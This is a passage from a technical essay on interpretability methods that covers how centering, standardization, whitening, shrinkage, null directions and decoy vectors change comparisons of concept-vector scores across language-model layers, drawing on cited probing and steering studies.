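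*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) uses this rule to convert a probe trained on standardized activations into one for raw activations. Dividing each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation leaves every score unchanged. If a coordinate has a standard deviation of 20, a weight of 1 on the standardized coordinate becomes 0.05 on the raw one.

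Whitening the example's activations gives three different late scores, depending on what the researcher does to v = (0.8, 0, 0.6) before rescaling it to length 1:

| Treatment of the vector | Late vector at length 1 | Early score | Late score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed like an activation difference | (0.98, 0, 0.18) | 1.6 | 0.98 |
| Left unchanged | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Transformed like probe weights | (0.32, 0, 0.95) | 1.6 | 0.32 |

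The score of 0.32 equals the one from score standardization because treating v as probe weights undoes the whitening. Dividing by the transformed vector's length then means dividing by √(vᵀΣv), the standard deviation of the score. A researcher can therefore compute a full covariance matrix for a correction that needs only one number. Computing the difference of means from already whitened activations avoids this mistake.

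### A decline with depth that standardization removed

In older models, standardization overturned the conclusion that the last layers lose word meaning as they specialize in the prediction task. Earlier work had suggested this because cosines between word representations in the final layers of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet showed little or no agreement with human judgments of how similar the words are.

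Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the comparison on 4,577 word pairs from four collections of human ratings. They averaged each word's activations over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences and correlated the pairs' cosines with the ratings, before and after several corrections. Standardization worked best and improved the correlation at all layers except the early ones in BERT. Cosines from the later layers then matched the ratings as well as those from the middle layers did, or better, so a few outlier dimensions had caused the apparent decline.

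Subtracting the average activation was enough in many cases, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier dimensions have very high variance as well as large means. Removing the top seven principal components still left poor agreement in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2, and removing a different number did not help GPT-2 much. Replacing the values in each activation with their ranks improved agreement at every layer, though often less than standardization did.

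The results are averages over hundreds of sentences, which removes much of the noise in a concept score for a single text. They are therefore useful mainly as a precedent in which the shape of a layer profile changed once two or three of the 768 coordinates stopped dominating it.

### Cosines between the directions of two models

Tsatsos recently measured how much standardization matters and found that the choice of version matters little. The study tests whether a probe for harmful requests still works when a successor replaces the model the probe was trained on. Each of four base models had two successors, a reasoning model trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1 and the developer's own chat model. The prompts came from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which even the safe ones contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?").

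The "safety direction" in each model is the average activation on unsafe prompts minus the average on safe prompts. Tsatsos computed it eight times, leaving out a different group of prompts each time, and compared the base model's direction with the reasoning model's. The table gives the average cosine similarities over the eight folds.

| Base model | Raw activations (range over folds) | Both divided by the base model's standard deviations | Each divided by its own |
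|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.875 (0.63 to 0.99) | 0.820 | 0.825 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.911 (0.84 to 0.99) | 0.818 | 0.826 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.912 (0.75 to 1.00) | 0.855 | 0.859 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.976 (0.92 to 1.00) | 0.861 | 0.868 |

The two standardized cosines differed by at most 0.013 at the layers chosen for the probes and by at most 0.025 at any layer. The raw cosines were higher and unstable. Tsatsos attributes this to the few coordinates with very large values and doesn't interpret the raw cosines.

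Part of the wide range in Qwen2.5-Math-7B may also come from selecting the layer separately for each fold. Seven folds used layers 17 to 19, and one used the last layer, where the software returns activations after the final normalization. But the standardized cosines came from the same layers, and their 95 percent interval was only ±0.007.

Massive activations could also push the raw cosine toward 1. The prompts have no start token, and the activations are averaged over the last eight tokens of each prompt. The Python question is only about eight tokens long, so some averages may include the first token, which would put the same extreme coordinates into both models' safety directions. Standardization would shrink these coordinates because they vary so much between short and longer prompts.

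The standardized cosines correspond to rotations of 31 to 35 degrees, yet the base model's probe worked about as well on the reasoning models as on the base models. The chance that an unsafe prompt outscores a safe one changed by between −1.1 and +1.0 percentage points, from base values of 88 to 93 percent. If the classes had equal variance in all directions, a probe off by an angle θ would keep cos θ of the available separation, or 82 to 86 percent here. The probes kept 88 to 98 percent. The variance is equal in all directions only after whitening, and Tsatsos standardized without whitening, which may explain some of the mismatch. The 95 percent intervals on the shares are also wide, at ±11 to ±19 points.

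The comparisons above are between two models at one layer. Two layers of one model can differ more because activation length and the outlier dimensions both change with depth, so I expect raw cosines between layers to be at least as unreliable.

### The causal inner product

Whitening can also use the covariance of something other than activations. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from the model's last step, where the probability of the next word y after a context x is proportional to

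exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

Here λ(x) is the vector the model computes for the context x, and γ(y) is the output vector of the word y. Multiplying every γ(y) by an invertible matrix A and every λ(x) by A⁻ᵀ leaves all the dot products, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. Because training depends only on the predictions, it does not favor the original coordinates over the new ones, even though the cosine between the directions for "male to female" and "English to French" can differ between them.

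Park and colleagues choose an inner product that makes the vectors of two concepts orthogonal whenever the concepts can vary independently, and they call such an inner product causal. Gender and the choice between English and French can vary independently, since all four combinations exist ("king", "queen", "roi" and "reine"), but "English to French" and "English to Russian" can't, because a word changed to French can't also be changed to Russian.

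Finding one directly would take reliable vectors for an enormous number of concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that such concepts are uncorrelated in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. Learning that the word is French, for instance, reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to the estimate that Park, Choe and Veitch give on their poster,

⟨γ̄, γ̄′⟩ = γ̄ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄′

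where γ̄ and γ̄′ are concept directions computed from differences between output vectors, such as "queen" minus "king". *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) describes the inverse covariance in this formula as a whitening matrix. The vocabulary has to supply the covariance because natural text can correlate concepts that are free to vary. If a corpus's French texts were mostly about men, its activations would vary along both directions together.

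The formula for reading a concept also gives a direction for steering it. Adding Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄ to a context's vector changes that concept without affecting the others, if the assumptions hold.

For layer profiles, the causal inner product is a poor substitute for whitening with activations. It uses Cov(γ), the covariance of the output-word vectors, which belong to the model's last step, so there is only one covariance for the whole model. Applying the same matrix at every layer leaves norm growth in place and doesn't adapt to outlier dimensions that appear or vanish with depth. Also, if Cov(γ)^(−1/2) multiplies the word vectors, its inverse, Cov(γ)^(1/2), has to multiply the activations, which stretches them along the directions in which word vectors vary most.

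Researchers still use whitening for the vocabulary itself, as in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026). *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) trained a network that breaks vectors into a small number of features, and found no coherent meaning in the features the network learned from unwhitened output vectors. This is some evidence for whitening, although coherence was judged by reading examples.

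Orthogonality after whitening is weaker evidence. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, cited by Yao and colleagues, that high-dimensional vectors tend to be nearly orthogonal anyway and that whitening can produce orthogonality by itself. If a vocabulary had no more words than the vectors have coordinates, whitening would make all word vectors almost exactly orthogonal, whatever the words meant. Real vocabularies are several times larger, so the effect is milder.

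### Choosing a geometry before measuring

Yao and colleagues make the general point that a claim about lengths or angles depends on which changes of coordinates count as mere changes of description. The span of a set of vectors and the rank of centered activations remain meaningful under any invertible linear change, but only rotations and uniform rescaling preserve cosines, and only rotations preserve lengths. When an analysis combines several steps, its conclusion is generally limited by the step that tolerates the fewest changes. For example, a difference of means makes sense in any coordinates, but the cosine between two such differences depends on a choice of geometry.

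The architecture restricts that choice, because a claim about what a model computes must hold under any change of coordinates that leaves the model's behavior the same. In standard dot-product attention, multiplying all of a head's queries by an invertible matrix and its keys by the inverse transpose does not affect the output, so cosines between keys describe a particular set of weights, not the function the model computes.

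The residual stream allows fewer linear changes. The query-key change doesn't affect it, and RMSNorm divides each activation by its ordinary length, which most linear changes would alter. The blocks therefore single out ordinary length and angle, up to rotation and overall scale. This weakens Park and colleagues' argument when it is applied to middle layers, because the argument considers only the last step of the model. Ordinary cosines still may not track meaning, and the outlier dimensions are a good reason to doubt that they do.

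Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one specific model and that the geometry is a fact about that model. But they argue that a researcher has to show that the geometry is stable across training runs before claiming anything more general.

A whitened profile uses a different geometry at every layer because each layer has its own covariance matrix Σ. The values can be compared across layers as numbers of standard deviations, but not as lengths in a shared space. A whitened vector from layer 10 therefore can't simply be reused at layer 20.

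### How many activations whitening needs

For a model with 4,096 coordinates, Σ contains about 8.4 million separate variances and covariances. If Σ is estimated from 4,096 or fewer activations, the estimate has no inverse. With slightly more activations, the inverse exists but is a very poor estimate of the true one.

If the true variance is 1 in every direction, whitening should change nothing. But when the covariance of 4,096-dimensional activations is estimated from 10,000 independent samples, a standard result of random matrix theory gives estimated variances from about (1 − 0.64)² ≈ 0.13 to (1 + 0.64)² ≈ 2.69, where 0.64 is √(4,096/10,000). The inverse of the estimated covariance would therefore multiply some directions by nearly 8 and others by less than 0.4.

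This noise makes the whitened score less sensitive. For normally distributed activations and a perfectly known class difference, a score based on n activations keeps on average about

√(1 − d/n)

of the best possible separation. That is 43 percent with 5,000 activations, 77 percent with 10,000 and 98 percent with 100,000. As with centering, samples with many tokens from the same text have to be larger still. Coordinate standardization is far less demanding. With 10,000 activations, each standard deviation is typically off by less than 1 percent.

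Whitening too few activations can also erase every difference between representations. Yao and colleagues cite a proof by Kornblith and colleagues that when there are at least as many coordinates as sampled inputs, a similarity measure that is unaffected by any invertible linear transformation cannot distinguish between two full-rank representations. Tsatsos used only 450 prompts on models whose activations have 3,584 to 5,120 coordinates, so plain whitening was not an option in that study.

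The concept vector needs a large sample too. If it comes from n₊ texts with the concept and n₋ texts without it, the squared length of its whitened error averages

d × (1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

With 20 texts of each kind and 4,096 coordinates, as in the first section, the squared length of the error is about 410, so its length is about 20. A concept that separates the classes by 2 standard deviations has a whitened length of 2. The cosine between the estimated vector and the true one would therefore be about 0.1, and it would rise only to 0.57 with 1,000 texts of each kind.

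### Low-variance noise and shrinkage

Whitening magnifies the directions in which activations barely vary. If the example's late layer had a fourth coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the concept vector had an error of 0.01 there, the raw score would hardly change. After whitening, the error would become 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, which is larger than the 0.16 in the coordinate that carries the concept. The late score would drop from 0.98 to 0.62.

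The usual repair is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with a simpler matrix before inverting it:

Σ_α = (1 − α)Σ + α(V/d)I

V/d is the average variance per coordinate and I is the identity matrix. Setting α = 0 gives full whitening, and setting α = 1 treats all directions alike. In the four-coordinate example, α = 0.01 raises the smallest variance from 0.0025 to about 1.13 and restores the late score to 0.96. Shrinkage also makes the matrix invertible when there are fewer activations than coordinates.

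An outlier dimension can make this formula shrink too much. If one coordinate has 99 percent of the total variance, the average variance is 100 times what it would be without that coordinate. Even α = 0.01 then roughly doubles the variance of each ordinary coordinate. Mixing Σ with its diagonal instead avoids this problem, and whitening with α = 1 then simply standardizes each coordinate.

Researchers can choose α by testing how well the score separates held-out labeled texts. They should choose it the same way at every layer, because differences in shrinkage can change the profile's shape. Keeping α constant doesn't fully solve this, since it has a stronger effect at layers where outliers inflate the average variance.

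### Dependence on the corpus

A standardized score is expressed in standard deviations, so it depends on the collection of texts used to compute them. Suppose the neutral texts in the example are all of one kind, so that the third coordinate at the late layer has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 20. The score's standard deviation falls from 12.6 to 4.2, and the standardized score triples from 0.32 to 0.96, although the model and the concept text have not changed.

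Whitening has the opposite effect. The third coordinate now varies little in the corpus, so whitening gives the vector's error there more weight, and the late score falls from 0.98 to 0.47. Whether whitening helps with an imperfect concept vector therefore depends on the corpus. It helps if the vector's error lies where activations vary a lot and does harm if the error lies where they vary little.

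Thresholds don't carry over between prompt collections either. Tsatsos standardized every coordinate using the XSTest prompts and set each probe's threshold to catch 90 percent of the unsafe prompts there. At those thresholds, the probes caught only 19 to 34 percent of the toxic prompts in the OR-Bench benchmark.

Using the same corpus at every layer prevents differences in the texts from changing a profile, but the corpus may still affect layers differently. If early-layer activations depend strongly on formatting and late-layer activations on topic, a corpus with uniform formatting and varied topics makes the early standard deviations unusually small, which inflates the early scores.

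### Differences in variance that get lost

Whitening gives every direction variance 1 at every layer, so it removes real changes in variance along with norm growth. Suppose an early layer barely separates formal from informal text, but a later layer separates them more widely, raising the standard deviation along the formality direction from 1 to 5. If the corpus used to estimate Σ contains both kinds of text, the whitened standard deviation is 1 at both layers.

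Computing Σ within classes, as Marks and Tegmark did, keeps the gap between the labeled classes out of the variance, but meaningful variation within a class still counts toward it. Suppose the gap between formal and informal texts grows from 4 at one layer to 8 at a second, while the standard deviation within each class grows from 2 to 4. The standardized gap is 2 at both layers. The wider spread could be noise or a finer representation of degrees of formality at the second layer.

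The model doesn't whiten its activations. In the three-coordinate example, the whitened score falls by about 40 percent between the two layers, but the coordinate that carries the concept reaches the next block at only a seventh of its earlier size. A researcher with a good estimate of Σ can still detect a concept easily even when it makes up very little of what the next block receives.

Plotting the gap and the standard deviation separately, beside their ratio, helps show why the ratio changes. In the example, the gap grows fivefold and the standard deviation 25-fold, so the standardized score falls to a fifth. The score would fall by the same amount if the standard deviation stayed constant and the gap shrank to a fifth.

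## Testing whether a difference between layers belongs to the concept

The direction that represents a concept can change from one layer to the next. Centering, length correction, standardization and whitening adjust the activations of one layer at a time, so they can't show which direction at layer 20 corresponds to a given direction at layer 10.

### How far concept directions turn

Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured how the directions for 17 concepts, such as formality, negation and deception, turn across the layers of 29 models. For each concept he used about 250 pairs of sentences, one with the concept and one without it, and computed the difference of means at every layer from the activations at the last token. He then divided each model's layers into segments, each around one peak in the separation between the two sets of sentences. On average, a concept had 2.2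 segments per model.

Over the 493 combinations of concept and model, the cosine between the direction at the start of a segment and the direction at its end averaged 0.285, or an angle of about 73 degrees. It was below 0.5 in 91.5 percent of the combinations. Even in Qwen2.5-3B, the model with the least turning, it averaged 0.49. Henry uses absolute cosines, so a complete reversal would count as no turning.

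Estimation error also lowers these cosines. Henry split the sentence pairs in half and computed the same direction from each half. In seven models, the two estimates had an average cosine of 0.97. But he made this check at the peak of the separation, where estimates are more reliable than at the start of a segment. For noise alone to explain the 0.285, estimates from two halves of the data would need a cosine of only about 0.04 at the start of the segment, assuming independent errors. That is unlikely for most segments but possible for the first one, which begins at the model's first layer. If most sentences end in the same punctuation mark, their last-token activations at that layer differ only by what a single attention block has brought in.

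The average also depends on how the method divides the layers, because a direction can turn further over a long segment than over a short one (segment length and cosine have a correlation of −0.53). The largest turn between two adjacent layers hardly depends on segment length. Its cosine averages 0.62, or about 52 degrees, so a direction can change a lot in a single layer.

In his earlier paper, Henry cites the finding by Sofroniew and colleagues that the geometry of emotion concepts is stable over much of a model's depth. The two results are compatible because if all emotion vectors rotate together, the cosines between them stay the same even though every vector points in a new direction.

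### Fixed vectors, per-layer vectors and learned maps

Suppose a concept separates two classes by 5 units at both the first and last layers of a segment, but its directions at those layers have a cosine similarity of only 0.285. Projecting both layers onto the first layer's unit vector gives a gap of 5 at the first layer and only 1.4 at the last, because the projection measures only the part of the separation that lies along the first layer's direction.

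When the vector is recomputed at each layer, the gap is 5 at both ends. This gap is the distance between the classes along whatever direction separates them at that layer, and that direction may represent different things at different layers. If the two sets of texts differ mainly in punctuation at layer 3 and in tone at layer 20, the profile plots two different distinctions as one curve.

Researchers can test whether a difference between layers belongs to the concept by scoring every layer's vector at every layer. In the resulting square table, each row shows the gaps for one vector across all layers, and the diagonal shows the gap for each vector at its own layer. A block of large gaps around the diagonal marks a range of layers that share a direction.

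One can also carry a vector v from layer 10 to layer 20 with a learned map. One fits a matrix M and a constant c so that Mh + c predicts a text's activation at layer 20 from its activation h at layer 10, then uses Mv at layer 20 in place of v. If the prediction were perfect, Mv would equal the difference of means at layer 20 for the same texts, and the map would add nothing to recomputing the vector. Otherwise, the difference between Mv and the recomputed vector is the part of the later contrast that the map can't predict from layer 10. Carrying a vector forward therefore helps to estimate how much of a later distinction comes from an earlier layer, but it doesn't guarantee that the vector keeps its meaning.

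With 4,096 coordinates, the map M has about 16.8 million entries, so fitting it takes as much care as whitening. M carries random directions forward as well as concept vectors, so any control has to pass through the same map. The tuned lens trains a map of this kind for each layer to approximate the model's final prediction. Henry leaves comparing the tuned lens with his own method to future work, so his results don't show whether vectors mapped between layers give better concept profiles.

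A layer's own derivatives can also be used to map a concept vector across that layer. If a small vector Δ is added to an activation, the layer's output changes by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of the layer's partial derivatives at that activation. The residual stream after the layer therefore changes by about Δ + JΔ. Patrawala and colleagues computed J in Llama 3.1 8B for 50 cases in which a layer partly undid the previous layer's output. Many of the strongest components of that output had an eigenvalue of J near −1, so the layer canceled them almost completely. Others had an eigenvalue near 0.5 and grew by about half. A concept's component could be canceled or amplified in the same way, and J changes from token to token, so no single matrix of this kind maps a concept vector across the layer for all texts.

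### Null directions and decoys

A null direction shows the profile the analysis produces without the concept. It has to go through the same steps as the concept vector at every layer, with the same texts, token positions, baseline and divisor.

The simplest null is a random direction, drawn from a normal distribution and scaled to length 1. In the three-coordinate example, the concept text's root-mean-square score on such a direction is 0.82 at the early layer and 29 at the late one. Its raw scores on the concept vector, 1.4 and 34, are 1.7 and 1.2 times as large, so dividing by the null turns the 24-fold rise into a slight fall. But this corrects only for length, because an activation h typically scores |h|/√d on a random direction, and dividing by that gives the raw cosine times the constant √d.

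Random directions are therefore a weak baseline. Henry removed each concept's direction from the activations just past the end of its segments and measured how well the classes still separated at the last layer. Separation fell by 66.3 percent on average, compared with 0.07 percent for random directions. In each of 472 combinations, removing the concept direction reduced separation more than removing any of the ten random ones. He left out the 21 combinations in which removing the concept direction didn't reduce separation. The comparison rules out that removing any direction would have the same effect, but chance overlap in so many dimensions already predicts a drop of about 0.07 percent for random directions.

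Vectors from a real model overlap more than random ones because they occupy fewer dimensions. To measure this, Patrawala and colleagues took the cosine between one layer's output on one token and the next layer's output on a different token. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, these cosines had a mean of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033, twice the 0.016 for random vectors in 4,096 dimensions. Random vectors would have that larger standard deviation in about 940 dimensions. A cosine of 0.07 is 4.5 standard deviations from the mean for random vectors, but only 2.3 from the mean of the measured cosines. The measurements cover only what layers add to the residual stream, so concept vectors need their own empirical null distribution.

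Shuffling the labels is one way to test whether a difference between layers belongs to the concept. The researcher keeps the texts, randomly reassigns the labels "with concept" and "without concept", and recomputes the vector and the gap between the classes at every layer. The researcher has to use the same shuffled labels at every layer, so that each shuffle yields a complete profile across layers.

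This control matters most when the same texts supply both the vector and the scores. The gap along a difference of means then equals the length of that difference, which is positive even if the two sets differ only by chance. With 20 texts of each kind in the example, shuffled labels give a typical gap of 0.3 at the early layer and 6.7 at the late one. The true labels give about 1.0 and 8.4, so the measured gap grows eightfold, but most of the late gap is noise. Scoring separate texts removes this bias, because gaps from shuffled labels then average zero.

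Shuffling can't reveal a systematic difference in wording between two sets of prompts, because it mixes the sets. A decoy vector can. It comes from the same recipe as the concept vector but contains no concept contrast. In their study of owl preferences, Vo and colleagues built one in three steps:

1. They subtracted the average activation for ten neutral prompts from the average for ten prompts about dolphins.
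2. They built a second dolphin vector in the same way from different dolphin prompts.
3. They subtracted one dolphin vector from the other and scaled the result to length 1.

They also built an owl–dolphin vector by subtracting a dolphin vector from an owl vector. After ten generations of training on number sequences, the students' displacements from the base model scored between 11.8 and 14.3 on this vector and between 11.7 and 12.2 on the decoy, which was built from two dolphin sets. Contrasts between random halves of neutral activations reached 9.1 to 13.0 at their 95th percentile. The positive owl–dolphin score is therefore not evidence of an owl preference. The sign of the decoy score is arbitrary, since swapping the two dolphin sets would reverse it, but its size shows how large a score this method of building vectors can produce on its own.

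Scoring against a random direction would not have revealed the problem. The students' displacements were about 95 units long along the teachers' direction alone, but a vector of length 100 typically scores only about 1.3 on a random direction in this model.

The decoy doesn't undermine the main result of the study. The score of about 95 on the teachers' direction is eight times the decoy's, and models that went through the same number training without an owl-loving ancestor scored between −0.95 and 0.13 on the teachers' direction. Adding the owl–dolphin vector to the base model at layer 25 produced a mention of owls in every answer, while adding the decoy did so in at most 1.3 percent of answers at any layer. The owl–dolphin vector therefore contains something specific to owls, even though the students' scores on it can't demonstrate an owl preference.

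Vectors for unrelated concepts, such as Lindsey's baseline of unrelated words, are another control. They share with the concept vector whatever the extraction method adds to every vector. If the profiles of "dust", "trumpets" and "aquariums" all rise between layers 10 and 15 on texts about aquariums, the rise probably isn't specific to aquariums. "Joy" would be a poor control for "pride" because the two concepts are related. The 500 concept vectors from Gemma3-27B described in the first section overlapped about 20 times as much as random directions, so a concept's profile can be much harder to distinguish from this control than from random directions.

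To test a difference between two layers, a researcher should compute the same difference for every control and compare the concept's difference with theirs. Beating the controls at layer 20 but not at layer 10 doesn't show that the layers differ, because the two results may lie just on either side of the threshold. With n controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so ten controls can't give a p-value below 0.09, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19. A researcher who picks the highest point of the concept's profile also has to pick the highest point of each control's profile.

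Comparisons between layers may also need a control for depth. Henry compared removing a concept's direction just past each segment with removing it at the segment's peak. The later removal left less separation at the last layer in 341 of 493 combinations (69 percent), which suggested that a direction is most useful once it has stopped turning. But a later removal also leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept. When he used other layers of similar depth for comparison, the rate fell to 53 percent, no better than chance, and he now attributes the advantage to depth. This second comparison is somewhat weak because it used the closest available layers, and removing similar directions at neighboring layers should have similar effects whether or not the turning matters.

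### Measuring the separation between classes

Some measures of separation don't depend on a score's offset or scale. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a random text with the concept outscores a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance. The standardized mean difference, or d′, is

d′ = (m₊ − m₋) / σ

where m₊ and m₋ are the average scores of the two classes and σ is the standard deviation within a class. If every score s at a layer becomes as + c, with a positive, then

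((a m₊ + c) − (a m₋ + c)) / (aσ) = (m₊ − m₋) / σ

so d′ stays the same. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, which doesn't change either. A mean offset corresponds to c, and norm growth that affects all texts equally corresponds to a.

In the example, d′ is 1.6 at the early layer and 0.32 at the late one, and AUC is 0.87 and 0.59, whether the scores are raw, centered or divided by the layer's average length. When scores are normally distributed with equal variance, AUC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both measures can still change under corrections that treat some texts or coordinates differently from others. For example, whitening raises the late layer's AUC to 0.76.

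Like any standardized score, both measures discard the size of the gap, so they can't show whether a change comes from the gap or from the scatter. The AUC also saturates, so doubling d′ from 4 to 8 raises it only from 0.998 to almost exactly 1. Although d′ doesn't saturate, a few massive activations can inflate σ and make a clear separation look small. Both measures need two labeled sets, so neither can track a concept through a single text.

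Small sets of texts make the profile noisy. With 20 texts of each kind and no real difference between the two kinds, the AUC has a standard error of about 0.09, so values of 0.4 or 0.6 are unremarkable.

Henry's separation score divides the distance between the class averages by the square root of the total variance within the classes. In the example, this gives 1.15 and 0.24. Variance in directions unrelated to the concept lowers the score, but the score expected by chance depends only on the number of texts. If the texts are independent, two sets that differ only by chance typically score √(1/n₊ + 1/n₋), where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of texts in each set. With 250 texts of each kind, that is 0.09 at every layer, whatever the norm of the activations.

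A vector can separate two sets of sentences well even when their labels misdescribe the difference between them. Human raters checked a sample of Henry's sentence pairs and found that, for 14 of the 17 concepts, most of the negative sentences lacked the concept. The negative sentences for moral valence, however, tended to be morally bad instead of neutral, so a vector could separate them perfectly from the positive ones without measuring whether a text has any moral content. Causation and deception had a milder version of the same problem.

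### An audit of concept steering

Choices of unit, layer and control can also create a trend across models. In August 2026, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, published an audit of four lines of research on language models that take their ideas from neuroscience. They tested 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters and applied four corrections:

1. They selected neurons, layers and steering strengths on one part of the data and measured the effect on the rest.
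2. They scaled steering vectors to length 1 and set the strength as a fraction of the activation length at that layer.
3. They required a concept's vector to favor that concept over a control concept, the control's vector to do the reverse, and random directions to do neither.
4. They compared results with shuffled labels or made-up concepts and reported confidence intervals.

Without these corrections, the effect of steering rose steadily with model size across five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues note that earlier steering studies had not claimed such a rise, and that the one systematic comparison of model sizes had found a decline. But the uncorrected vectors were between 12 and 27 percent as long as the activations, with no clear relation to model size, so the same coefficient produced a different steering strength, relative to the activations, in each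 model. With the corrections, steering worked at every size, and its effect grew by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95 percent interval from −0.11 to 0.73, which includes zero.

The audit is better evidence that the uncorrected trend was unreliable than that no trend exists. Wu and colleagues obtained the interval by resampling concepts, so it leaves out the variation between models, whose effects ranged from 6.9 to 17.2 in no clear order. They conclude that correcting any one of the units, the measure of success, or the choice of layer and strength is enough to remove the trend. However, their breakdown uses the corrected measure throughout and varies only the other two. This suggests that correcting the measure alone removes the trend, but it doesn't test either of the other corrections alone.

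| Conclusion tested | After the corrections |
|---|---|
| Larger models are easier to steer | No detectable trend, but steering works at every size |
| Models contain a linear map of the world | Holds in all 17 models (R² of 0.43 to 0.68 for latitude and longitude, near zero with shuffled labels) |
| Number neurons respond more and more strongly to larger numbers | Number size is strongly encoded, but some neurons peak at intermediate numbers, and selection by linear correlation had missed them |
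| Chinese and English depend on separate neurons | Both halves hold in only 5 of 17 models, and another way of ranking neurons changes which language separates more reliably |

Single neurons separated concepts much less well on data that had not been used to select them. In one representative model, the best neurons had a d′ of about 6 on the selection data and about 2 on new data, where several fell below the null from made-up concepts.

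The audit compares models, not layers, but its corrections also apply to layer profiles. Its result on layers is less certain. Steering worked best at 80 percent of depth in all five Qwen3 models, but that was the deepest of the three settings tested (40, 60 and 80 percent). In a separate sweep of four models, which went up to 90 percent, the strongest effects were also in late layers.

### The example under every correction

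The table lists the concept text's scores in the three-coordinate example, followed by the measures of separation. The sections on each correction explain the calculations.

| Score | Early layer | Late layer | The late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1.4 | 34 | leads |
| Centered, concept vector at its natural length | 0.8 | 20 | leads |
| Centered, concept vector at length 1 | 0.8 | 4 | leads |
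| After RMSNorm, with gains of 1 and 3 | 1.71 | 3.5 | leads |
| Cosine of the centered activation | 0.8 | 0.8 | ties |
| Cosine of the raw activation | 0.99 | 0.68 | trails |
| After RMSNorm, with gains of 1 | 1.71 | 1.17 | trails |
| Ratio to the neutral text's raw score | 2.3 | 1.13 | trails |
| Centered cosine, averaged over individual texts | 0.62 | 0.25 | trails |
| Centered, divided by the typical distance from the mean | 0.92 | 0.19 | trails |
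| Centered, divided by the typical activation length | 0.60 | 0.074 | trails |
| Score standardization (equal to d′) | 1.6 | 0.32 | trails |
| Coordinate standardization or whitening | 1.6 | 0.98 | trails |
| AUC of the raw or centered scores | 0.87 | 0.59 | trails |
| AUC after standardizing coordinates or whitening | 0.87 | 0.76 | trails |

The late layer scores lower in most rows, but the number of such rows isn't evidence that the concept is weaker there, because many of the scores are divided by a quantity that the same outlier dimension inflates. From the early layer to the late one, the concept's shift grows 5-fold, the scatter in its own coordinate 10-fold, and the typical activation length 41-fold. Whether the concept seems to strengthen or fade depends mainly on which of these quantities, if any, the score divides by.

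### Matching the score to the question

The research question determines which score is appropriate.

| Question | Concept vector | Score | Baseline | Null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At which layer is the concept easiest to detect? | New at each layer | AUC or d′ on separate texts | Texts without the concept | Shuffled labels and decoys |
| Does an early layer's contribution stay in the stream? | Fixed, from that layer | Projection, not divided by length | Matched neutral prompt | Decoys from the same layer |
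| How much of the next block's input is the concept? | New at each layer | Centered projection divided by the median activation length | Layer average at the same kind of token | Decoys and unrelated concepts |
| Which of several related concepts does a text express? | New for each concept and layer | Standardized score | Average over the related concepts | Unrelated concepts |
| Did training change the concept's strength? | From other training runs | Displacement divided by the median activation length | Original model on the same prompt | The same training without the concept, and decoys |
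| Does the concept keep its direction? | New at each layer | Cosine between the layers' vectors | None | Agreement between split halves at both layers |

The procedure is then the same for any row that compares layers:

1. Choose the question, the score and the layers to compare before looking at the profile.
2. Fix the token positions. Leave out the first token and the first period or newline, and check whether the software returns the last layer after the final normalization.
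3. Divide the texts into two parts. Use one part to compute the concept vector, the baseline and the divisor, and the other to compute the scores.
4. Build at least 99 null directions with the same recipe and the same number of texts, and run each one through every layer.
5. Compute the difference between the layers for the concept and for each null direction. Count how many of the null differences are at least as large.
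6. Plot the gap between the classes, the scatter within them and the median activation length next to the corrected profile, so that readers can see which of them produced its shape.
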